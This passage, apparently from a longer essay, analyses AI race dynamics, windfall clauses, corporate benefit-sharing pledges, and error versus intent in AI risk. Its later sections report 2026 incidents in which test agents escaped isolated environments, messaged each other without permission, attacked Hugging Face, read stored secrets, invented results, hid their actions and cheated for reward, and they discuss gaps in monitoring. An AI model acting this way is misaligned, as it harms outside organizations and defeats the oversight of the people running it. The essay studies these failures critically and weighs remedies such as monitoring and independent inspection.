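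Paying competitors directly would be difficult. *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers giving the money to investors in all the companies trying to build AGI, but warns that this would probably break antitrust law. Ordinary investments already share the benefits between competitors a little. Google, for example, would lose less if Anthropic won, because it owns part of Anthropic.

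If everyone on Earth received an equal payment, the founders of the losing companies would get it too, but they are already so rich that even $3 million a year would hardly console them. The money would mean more to their employees, who might then be less willing to work through the night on a product they thought was unsafe.

The forum post's main objection is that a windfall clause could make racing more attractive to the person in charge. Suppose a chief executive owns 10 percent of a company. Without a clause, he gets 10 percent of the profits. If the company has to give half of its profits to good causes and he chooses the causes, he gets 5 percent for himself and control of another 50 percent. He could not spend that 50 percent on luxuries, but many founders care more about their political projects. If he values a dollar for his projects at 50 cents of his own money, the clause triples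 his expected reward from winning, from 10 percent of the profits to the equivalent of 30 percent.

The clause might also make losing worse for the winner's competitors. Ordinary profits go to a wide range of shareholders, who may include the losing executives and their pension funds. Under the clause, much of that money would instead go to the winner's favorite causes, which a competitor may detest.

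One reader replied that O'Keefe and colleagues had suggested paying the money into a trust outside the company's control. The post's author answered that no company had yet set up a binding trust of this kind, and that executives would have a lot of influence over its design. The post recommends that every company name the same beneficiaries in advance. A founder who loses then knows the money will go where his own company would have sent it. O'Keefe and colleagues' proposals for outside review and public elections of those who distribute the money would also help, if companies adopted them before anyone knew who would win.

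### Who would make a winner pay

A company that owed large sums under the clause would be among the most powerful organizations in the world. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that it might find loopholes, defeat every legal challenge, or bribe and threaten judges and lawmakers. They suggest giving the distributors of the money an ownership stake in the company and access to any AI that would help the company in court. They do not claim these measures would be enough.

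Some loopholes are easy to close. The contract can count the profits of subsidiaries. A company also gains nothing by selling its AI for a fair price to a buyer that hasn't signed, because the price counts as profit. A company that spends all its revenue on new data centers and factories is harder to deal with. It reports no profit, however powerful it becomes, so if its founder wants control more than dividends, it might never owe anything. Basing the payments on market value would help, but the company could then owe money in a year when it made no profit.

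A promise to share the benefits does less to reduce risk during the race if the teams doubt that the winner will keep it. Suppose each team thinks there is only a 50 percent chance that the winner will keep its word. If the promised share is a third and the teams have linear wants, *e* falls to 0.8 instead of 0.5, and the risk when nobody knows the teams' capabilities is about 38 percent instead of 0. If the promised share is 1 percent and the teams have logarithmic wants, the risk with public information is about 52 percent instead of 30.

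Handing over shares now is more convincing than promising money later, because the winner would have to take away something people already own to back out. But the owners would still depend on courts to protect them, and a company can reduce the value of their stake by issuing more shares.

### What happened to OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI made a promise of this kind in 2019, when it set up a for-profit company under the control of its nonprofit. The first investors could earn at most 100 times their investment, and the nonprofit would receive anything above the investors' limits. O'Keefe and colleagues mention the cap as one possible form of windfall clause.

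In May 2025, Altman told employees that OpenAI would replace the cap with ordinary shares. He wrote that the cap had made sense when one project seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not in a world with many successful AGI companies. The change took effect that October. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the company and the right to more shares if the share price rose more than tenfold over 15 years. Microsoft held about 27 percent, and employees and other investors held the rest.

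The new arrangement is better for the nonprofit if OpenAI is moderately successful, but worse in the extreme case that the cap was meant for. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the cap would have let investors and employees take the first $1 trillion that OpenAI ever paid out. If the company paid out $1 trillion in total, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the cap, but a 26 percent stake would bring it $260 billion. If the company paid out $10 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $9 trillion under the cap, compared with $2.6 trillion from its stake. Its right to extra shares would narrow this gap but probably not close it.

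Altman's reason for the change is only partly convincing. If no company was going to dominate, investors would rarely have reached the cap, and removing it would have been worth little to them. Yet some had made part of their funding conditional on a new structure. They may have wanted simpler shares that were easier to sell, but they may also have wanted a larger part of any windfall.

OpenAI gave up its profit cap without breaking a contract or defying a court. It negotiated with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise its nonprofit on the public's behalf and set conditions for allowing the change. Their role shows that outsiders can still influence an AI company while it depends on the law and on investors. But the change also suggests that a company may abandon a promise to share a distant windfall before the windfall is close, since OpenAI gave up its cap while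 it still had to compete for money and before any windfall had arrived.

### Offers and demands in 2026

In October 2026, Anthropic said it would put 5 percent of its shares into a public benefit fund if its stockholders agreed. According to the Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX, Anthropic plan to share wealth with the public* (2026), the fund will be a company that Anthropic owns, and it may give money to nonprofits or directly to "specific populations". It will not pay for lobbying or political donations. By Anthropic's count, the fund and earlier pledges by founders and employees dedicate about a fifth of its stock to the public benefit.

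The Blaze's *Big Tech plans 'universal basic income' fund* (2026), a hostile article in a conservative outlet, reports that the company will add another 2 percent for every 50 percent it grows. If so, the fund resembles a windfall clause in that the public's share would rise with the company's success.

Investors might value Anthropic at up to $2 trillion when it goes public, although that figure is uncertain. Five percent of the company would then be worth $100 billion, or $12.50 for each person in the world. The total could pay for a great deal of medical research or support many people who lose their jobs, but it would not make anyone feel they had shared in the victory.

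Elon Musk responded by recommending that companies give shares directly to the public. He promised SpaceX stock to "every kid in America" in 2027, without explaining how. The Los Angeles Times put the value at close to $11 billion, or about one share ($148) per child.

Neither offer is yet a binding promise to particular people. Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have not decided who will choose the beneficiaries or how open the process will be. Phil Buchanan, who runs the Center for Effective Philanthropy, welcomed Anthropic's commitment but said he would wait for evidence before getting too excited. The forum post raises concerns about the same gaps, because a fund that the company owns could end up serving its executives' preferences.

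Politicians have proposed taking a share of the benefits rather than waiting to be given one. President Trump has said he wants the public to get a cut of the AI boom (Hembree, 2026, *Who Gets the AI Money?*). Senator Bernie Sanders wants Americans to own half of the AI companies through a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund (Hale, 2026, *The time has come to reclaim what was stolen from us*). *Silicon Valley Socialism* (Cameron, 2026) puts the fund's value at $7 trillion and objects that AI companies are very different from the industries that usually pay for such funds.

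Seven trillion dollars is about $20,000 for each American. If the fund earned 5 percent a year after inflation, it could pay each of them roughly $1,000 a year without shrinking. A company would also find the fund harder to cancel than its own promise, at least while it still had to obey the government.

But public ownership could create new reasons to race. A government that owned half of every AI company would lose money whenever it slowed them down. Sharing the profits among Americans would also give people in China no more reason to accept an American company winning. Only sharing the benefits abroad could weaken the motive for countries to race each other, and neither Sanders's fund nor Musk's gift does that.

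Anthropic and OpenAI may have selfish reasons to support public funds. Zuckerman, in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that they may be looking for protection against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle to make a profit. If so, people may benefit even if the companies don't care about them. But the companies would lose that reason to share once they no longer needed the government's protection.

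### Fear, indifference and spite

Sharing the benefits removes fear only if the frightened side believes the promise to share. In the earlier example, a rival could attack now or wait until the leader's AI was ready, and it could expect 40 units from attacking. Suppose the leader gives the rival 10 units this year and promises another 35 next year. If the leader breaks the promise, the rival can expect only 7.2 units next year. The rival should therefore wait only if it thinks there is at least an 82 percent chance that the leader will keep the promise. Even if the leader promised 50 units next year, the most it would give up to avoid a war, that chance would have to be at least 53 percent.

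Sharing the profits also wouldn't protect people from some of the things they fear. A founder may worry that the winner of the AI race will imprison him, and a country may worry about losing its independence. They would need a share of control as well as money, such as seats on the board or the right to inspect the winner's systems.

Sharing the benefits works better against indifference, because a company that must give away part of its profits gains less from harmful shortcuts. In the earlier example of a precaution that mostly protected outsiders, the company's owner would buy it only if *a*, his regard for others, was above 0.05. If the company had to give away half of its profits, it would gain only half as much by skipping the precaution, so he would buy it if *a* was above 0.025, though an owner with no regard for others would still skip it.

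O'Keefe and colleagues also consider the risk that a company will feel its generosity entitles it to behave badly elsewhere, which psychologists call moral licensing. They think the clause would be worth having anyway. But a company that shares its profits while poisoning a river may do more harm than one that does neither, and the people it harms may not receive any of the profits.

Bystanders get a share of the benefits only if the agreement includes them. A fund for American children does nothing for a garment worker in Bangladesh who loses her job to AI. An agreement between two rivals could leave outsiders with less if the rivals stop competing and divide all the gains between themselves. Outsiders would still benefit from safer development, but they would have no right to any of those gains.

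Sharing the benefits can reduce envy substantially, but only if the share is large. The envious team in the earlier example had an enmity of about 1.5 towards a rival that stood to win 1,000 units. If the rival wins and gives the team 1 percent of the winnings, the team's enmity falls only to about 1.47, so it would still prefer a disaster to losing. If the rival gives it a third, its enmity falls to about 0.73. But no share of the money will satisfy a founder who insists on being first.

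Spite is different because a spiteful winner dislikes what sharing is supposed to achieve. If it wants other people to suffer, it has a reason to break its promise to share even when it could keep that promise without losing anything. Before the race ends, a spiteful developer may also use other people's fear of it to demand a larger share.

In a note added to the Arbital entry in 2023, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with an example of how far such demands could go. Suppose that people bargain over the future, and that if they fail to agree, one person chosen at random will decide everything. One percent of them want to create a hell for everyone else, which would be 100 times as bad as a good future is good. Without an agreement, the others have a 99 percent chance of a future worth 1 and a 1 percent chance of a future worth −100. On average this is slightly worse than nothing, so they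 would do better to give the cruel minority all the resources in return for being left alone.

Yudkowsky thought this was reason enough not to bargain from such a starting point. But several developers racing to build something that would let the winner do as it likes are already starting from something much like a lottery for dictator.

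## Harm by design error and harm by intent

The winner of such a lottery could do as it liked only if its AI did what it intended, which is the sixth premise of the argument from abundance. If that premise is false, the winner may never get the world it wanted, whether it is cruel or generous, and even a generous winner may ruin everyone by mistake.

Bostrom worried that the makers of a superintelligence would build it to serve only themselves, or would make an honest mistake. If a well-meaning team designed its goals badly, the machine might turn the Earth, and then more and more of space, into paperclip factories. A subtler mistake could lead to a "false utopia", a world that seems desirable to us now but lacks something essential to a flourishing life.

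He also argued that a superintelligence with a clear top goal would not rationally change it, because doing so would make it less likely to achieve that goal. He meant this as reassurance that a friendly system would stay friendly, but the same reasoning suggests that either failure would last. Nobody could persuade the paperclip maker to do anything else, but there would be slightly more hope with a system whose goal is to serve its owner, since the owner could have a change of heart and tell it to help other people.

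Bostrom suggested asking the superintelligence to work out what people really mean by a request. This would guard against careless wording, but it would help a selfish owner as much as a kind one.

### Terrorists and well-meaning researchers

In 2004, Yudkowsky argued that the intentions of an AI's makers would make no difference unless the makers first solved the technical problem of giving it a goal. When people asked him what would happen if al-Qaeda programmers wrote an AI, he answered that the solar system would end up covered in tiny copies of the Qur'an. Well-meaning people would do no better. If they trained an AI to make humans smile, it might fill the solar system with tiny smiling faces. If users rewarded an AI by pressing a button, it might devote the solar system to recording an ever larger reward.

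He thought it was easier to choose something nice for a superintelligence to do than to design one that does not wipe out humanity by accident. Someone who fails at the design never gets to carry out the choice. He would therefore worry about terrorists only once he no longer had to fear clever, well-meaning university researchers with plenty of investors' money. He expected the same outcome from either group and thought the researchers were far more likely to get there first. He thought people were drawn to the question about terrorists mainly because arguing about politics feels like progress.

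His prediction about who would build transformative AI first looks right so far. The most capable systems come from companies that say they want to benefit humanity, and no terrorist group is close to matching them. But most developers fall somewhere between terrorists and altruists, and a self-interested company can hire the same researchers as an altruistic one.

Yudkowsky also suggested that terrorists skilled enough to solve the technical problem might be unusually cautious, since they would have had to notice and correct many of their own mistakes. This is a weak reason to hope that skill and good judgment go together, because fear of making a mistake is different from concern for other people. A would-be dictator might check his work carefully to make sure he got the dictatorship he wanted. He could also copy methods that more scrupulous people had invented.

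### How well current systems obey

Chatbots are easier to direct than the AI systems in these examples, or nobody could sell them. Someone who asks a chatbot for help making people smile will get jokes or ideas for a party. Chatbots learn from vast amounts of human writing and then from people's ratings of their answers, so they pick up much of what a request leaves unsaid. Larger models have generally been better at understanding what people want, although Yudkowsky believed that more computing power would make it easier to destroy humanity and would not help at all with building a friendly AI.

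An AI system can understand a request and still do something else. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, documented 44 incidents in which major developers' agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks without constant direction) acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Some agents invented results, and some tried to hide what they had done. The agents also completed a great many tasks without trouble, so the number of incidents alone doesn't show how reliable they are.

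OpenAI's agents attacked other companies' computers in 2026 during a test of their ability to find and use weaknesses in software. The case resembles the reward button example. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of its models had ever solved. Agents stuck on these tasks began looking for the answers on the other companies' computers. Most already had the answer they needed, but they wrongly believed that the scoring program would also check how they had found it. They kept up the attack for days without improving their scores.

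Other findings from the same test are more encouraging. Some agents refused to join in, and one called the others' conduct "clearly unethical". When OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT, it found that a model's tendency to break into outside systems could fall more than a hundredfold. The company made this measurement itself, on a single test, but the result suggests that a system's obedience depends heavily on the precautions its makers choose.

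Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety company Apollo Research, called the episode clear evidence that the world doesn't know how to build powerful agents safely (CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say*). That is compatible with the progress since 2004, because an assistant that does the right thing 99 times out of 100 can be very useful, while a single failure by a system that controls an army could be disastrous.

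Makers' intentions therefore affect current systems, though good intentions alone do not make the systems safe. Yudkowsky's claim was about a superintelligence that rewrites itself until nobody can stop it, and the behavior of today's chatbots is not a direct test of that claim.

### Dividing up the risk

How much intentions matter depends on how often the system works. Let *q* be the chance that it does what its makers intend, *h* the chance of grave harm if it does not, and *m* the chance that they use it to do grave harm if it does. The total risk is

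(1 − *q*)*h* + *qm*

The first part is the risk from error and the second is the risk from intent. The table shows both when *h* is 0.5 and *m* is 0.05. All these values are invented for illustration.

| *q* | Risk from error | Risk from intent | Total risk | Intent's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 35% | 1.5% | 36.5% | 4% |
| 0.8 | 10% | 4% | 14% | 29% |
| 0.91 | 4.5% | 4.5% | 9% | 50% |
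| 0.95 | 2.5% | 4.8% | 7.3% | 66% |
| 0.99 | 0.5% | 5% | 5.5% | 91% |

The first row is closest to the case Yudkowsky had in mind. When systems usually fail, it hardly matters whether their makers are kind. As systems become more reliable, the total risk falls, but the risk from intent rises because people with bad intentions can carry them out. Error and intent contribute equally to the risk when *q*/(1 − *q*) equals *h*/*m*, which in this example is at a *q* of about 0.91.

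Making a system more obedient reduces the total risk only if *h* is greater than *m*. If a sadistic dictator has an *m* of 0.7, for example, raising *q* from 0.8 to 0.95 increases the total risk from 66 to 69 percent.

The formula has no separate term for the harm done by an owner who runs his factories exactly as he planned and overheats the planet as a side effect. By Duff's test he doesn't intend the overheating, but it isn't a design error either. Such cases are best counted under *m*, which then covers harm the makers knowingly accept as well as harm they want.

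### Errors with a motive behind them

The formula also makes error and intent look more separate than they are. A developer chooses how much testing to do, so *q* can fall because of indifference or, as in the race model, haste.

Suppose a company would reach a *q* of 0.95 if it took its time but only 0.8 if it raced. If it races, the total risk is 14 percent, of which 10 points come from error. Slowing down would remove 7.5 of those 10 points, so only 2.5 come from mistakes the company would have made anyway. The other 11.5 points of the total come from haste or harmful intent. An engineer who investigated a failure afterwards might find only a faulty component, even if the company had skipped the test that would have revealed the fault.

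This also casts doubt on the idea that good and bad developers are equally dangerous. Suppose two developers are equally likely to win. The careful one has a *q* of 0.95 and an *m* of 0.01. The callous one has a *q* of 0.65, because it neglects precautions that protect other people, and an *m* of 0.09. The total risk is about 3 percent if the careful developer wins and 23 percent if the callous one does. Three-quarters of the callous developer's risk comes from error. People would therefore have good reason to care about a developer's character even if they expected accidents to cause most of the harm.

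The 272 experts surveyed for the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* ranked competition between developers and the concentration of power among the five most severe dangers of the next five years. Competition mainly makes errors more likely, while concentrated power gives people who mean harm more opportunities. The rankings are only judgments, and they assume that companies and governments take no additional precautions.

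### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. CBS News reports that about 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages without permission, and that around 700 of them took part in the attack. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), they ran their own programs on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. They also broke into OpenAI's systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets.

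OpenAI described these as "dangerous actions that no human directed", and nobody has produced evidence to the contrary. Harm was therefore not the company's end. By Duff's test, it was not a means either, because OpenAI wanted to measure the agents' skills and could have done so just as well if they had stayed inside the evaluation. There is also no sign that its staff thought an attack was practically certain. That leaves recklessness, negligence or accident, and which one it was depends on what the staff knew and what precautions they took.

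The company had received several warnings. According to the blog post *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, a paper published in May, with co-authors from OpenAI and Anthropic, had reported that agents taking this test looked for weaknesses outside their assigned targets. For this reason, 90 of one model's 210 successes did not count. Using the wrong weakness within a test is much less alarming than attacking another company, so the paper did not make the attack obvious in advance, but later warnings were more specific.

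| Date in 2026 | Warning | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw agents using the internet without permission and one using a message board | The tests went on |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool detected suspicious activity, which staff traced to the message board | The staff on call decided not to stop the test |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity crashed a shared service | The security team repaired it, and testing resumed |
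| 19 July | Another alert led to a wider investigation | OpenAI began stopping the tests and linked the agents to the attack the next day |

The best argument for calling the attack an accident is that OpenAI ran the agents on isolated virtual computers it had tested beforehand, and the agents escaped through previously unknown flaws. But OpenAI had left out many of the safeguards it uses in public products, and it did not run the programs that monitor agents' reasoning on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems.

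The company said it was trying to find out what the models could do. That may justify removing safeguards that make a model refuse a task, but it doesn't explain why nobody was monitoring its agents, since a monitor can raise an alarm without making the agents less capable.

Negligence seems the best description of the company's conduct as a whole. Recklessness would require that someone understood the danger and let the test continue. The staff on call in June might have done that, depending on what they thought the alert meant. OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the July crash did not know about the message board, although another team had seen an agent using it in May. When knowledge is split up like this, a company can be badly careless even if none of its employees is reckless.

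In its technical report, as quoted by Axios, OpenAI concedes that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In the shorter account, it writes that some of them "should have" done so, which comes closer to admitting fault. The legal publication Lawfare had criticized the company for describing the failure as neither negligence nor a badly configured test. Such a description benefits a company by drawing attention to the system's power and away from what the staff did.

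Commercial motives may have contributed to the fault itself. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI had trained the main model involved to be "highly persistent and diligent" and to work with other agents. Customers would pay for these qualities. But an agent that never gives up is dangerous when its task is impossible. OpenAI also believes that the unauthorized messages resulted from the model's training in teamwork. The company had also rewarded some agents that succeeded by cheating, apparently by accident. None of this shows that OpenAI left its monitors off to save time or money, and it has since paused some of its work at considerable cost.

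Much of the evidence about OpenAI's state of mind comes from OpenAI. The company let three outside researchers investigate but limited their investigation to the week of the attack, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. The researchers had so much material that they relied on one of the models involved in the attack to analyze it. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that they did not catch the model lying but were not confident that they would have noticed. Another group later found about 18,000 more messages between OpenAI's agents on a German website, some dating back to May. Investigations by state attorneys general may uncover more.

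### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to begin reviewing its own tests on 23 July. Anthropic checked more than 141,000 test runs and found that its models had broken into three organizations (Chan (2026), *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*). The cause was a "configuration error" that had connected the models to the open internet (bne IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* (2026)). According to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*, all three models wrongly assumed they were still attacking simulated targets.

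OpenAI's agents went beyond their task, and some noted that they were doing so. Anthropic's models, by contrast, were doing roughly what the testers had asked, but people had set up the test in a way that meant the targets could be real. A model that checked more carefully whether its targets were real might have prevented this, but a more obedient one would not have.

Anthropic's case is closer to ordinary negligence or accident, since there have been no reports that its staff ignored a warning. The models had their usual safety training, but Anthropic acknowledges that they ran without the filters and monitoring it uses in public products. The earliest break-in happened in April, and the company took about three months to notice. It started looking only after a competitor admitted to a similar problem. It then acted quickly, stopping all its cybersecurity tests on the first day of the review,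 identifying the three cases on the second, and notifying the organizations within four days of starting.

Three incidents in 141,000 runs is one in every 47,000. If few of the runs were connected to the internet, the rate among those that were must have been much higher. Even at the lower rate, a system that carries out a million tasks a day would go badly wrong about 21 times a day, so a developer cannot judge its safety by the success rate on a single task. The *q* in the formula therefore has to describe everything the system does while it has the power to cause grave harm.

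### Who answers for an agent?

These cases are legally difficult because liability usually depends on what a person intended. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) asks whether a company could be liable under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, when the intruder is an autonomous agent. The Act's central offenses require someone to access a computer knowingly or intentionally. The law firm Mishcon de Reya thinks the Act would probably have prohibited the reported actions if a human had carried them out, but no individual operator directed them.

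The firm also sees a possible gap in Britain's older hacking law, passed in 1990, and asks whether it should be an offense to negligently or recklessly release a system that can cause real harm by hacking. Such an offense would fit errors with a motive behind them, because prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone wanted the harm. But if "release" covered only public products, the offense would not have covered either of the 2026 cases, which began in private tests.

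### How researchers classify the risks

In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), researchers at MIT and elsewhere, collect descriptions of AI risks from 74 documents and classify them by cause. The March 2026 version contains 1,725 risks. They classify 35 percent as intentional, 35 percent as unintentional and the rest as unclear. They attribute 42 percent to the decisions or actions of AI systems and 38 percent to those of humans. The rest involve both or have no clear cause.

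Two combinations correspond roughly to Bostrom's two routes. Risks that humans cause intentionally after a system's release make up 18 percent of the total, and risks that an AI system causes unintentionally after release make up 14 percent. The match is loose because the first group includes criminals' misuse of chatbots they did not build.

Slattery and colleagues counted how often the documents mention each kind of risk but did not estimate how likely or severe the risks are, so the even split does not mean that intent and error are equally dangerous. They also define a risk as intentional if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal. By that standard, a factory owner who knowingly pollutes a river without malice causes intentional harm, although Duff would call it a side effect. Each risk gets only one label for intent, so an unexpected failure that happens because a company rushed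 has no obvious place. The collection does include competition between developers as a separate subject, and Slattery and colleagues accept that many risks arise from interactions between people and machines.

### Different remedies

Careful testing and alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people want, mainly reduce harm from design errors. Law, outside oversight and limits on any one group's power can also reduce intentional harm.

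| Remedy | Effect on design error | Effect on intended harm |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | Makes failures rarer | Can make the system more useful to a harmful owner |
| Monitoring by the developer | Catches failures earlier | Little, if the owner wants the harm |
| Independent inspection | Finds failures that the developer missed or hid | Can reveal harmful orders |
| Penalties for careless testing or release | Make haste more expensive | Deter owners whom courts can still punish |
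| Shared control of the system | May slow the response to a failure | Makes it harder for one person to misuse it |

Which kind of remedy does more good depends on how reliable systems already are. With the earlier values and a *q* of 0.8, halving the chance that the system fails would reduce the total risk from 14 percent to 9.5 percent, while halving *m* would reduce it only to 12 percent. At a *q* of 0.95, halving the chance of failure would reduce the risk from 7.3 to 6.1 percent, but halving *m* would reduce it to 4.9 percent. Waiting until the systems work to introduce checks on intent would still be risky, because legislatures and courts act slowly, and an owner with a reliable and very powerful system could resist new limits.

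OpenAI's changes after the July attack respond directly to what went wrong, and most are meant to guard against error. OpenAI now requires monitoring of agents' reasoning whenever its more capable models use tools in training or tests. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company is also training its models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from unauthorized agents. But if OpenAI's leaders ordered an attack, the alarms would go to people who worked for them.

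Outsiders therefore need information that the developer can't withhold. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of serious incidents, with permission to run the models and examine the training data (The Decoder). *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) argues for stronger requirements to share information. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, five days before OpenAI publicly admitted that its agents were responsible, but a victim with weaker security might never have noticed the attack.

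In an interview with The Indian Express, US congressman Suhas Subramanyam complained that reporting such incidents is still voluntary. He supports two bills that would set up independent oversight and a way to shut down dangerous models. Compulsory reporting would help with both kinds of harm, although it would help less against a developer willing to lie. A power to shut models down would protect the public only while the government could enforce it and did not want to misuse the models itself.

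Developers could also train systems to refuse seriously harmful orders, even from their owners. If a system refused half of such orders, the risk from intent would fall by about half. Some agents refused to join the attack on Hugging Face, so such refusals can happen, though many other agents carried on. But a system that can overrule its owner is harder to correct when its judgment is faulty, so this training may make some errors worse. The owner might also remove the training, unless someone outside the company can check.

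A similar conflict arises over how many developers there should be. Merging the competing projects would end the race and give the engineers more time, but it would also put one group in charge of everything. Suppose that a merger raised *q* from 0.8 to 0.95 but also raised *m* from 0.05 to 0.15, because fewer people could stop the leaders. The total risk would rise from 14 to about 17 percent. The merger would reduce the total risk only if *m* stayed below about 0.12, for example because outsiders could inspect the project and remove its leaders.
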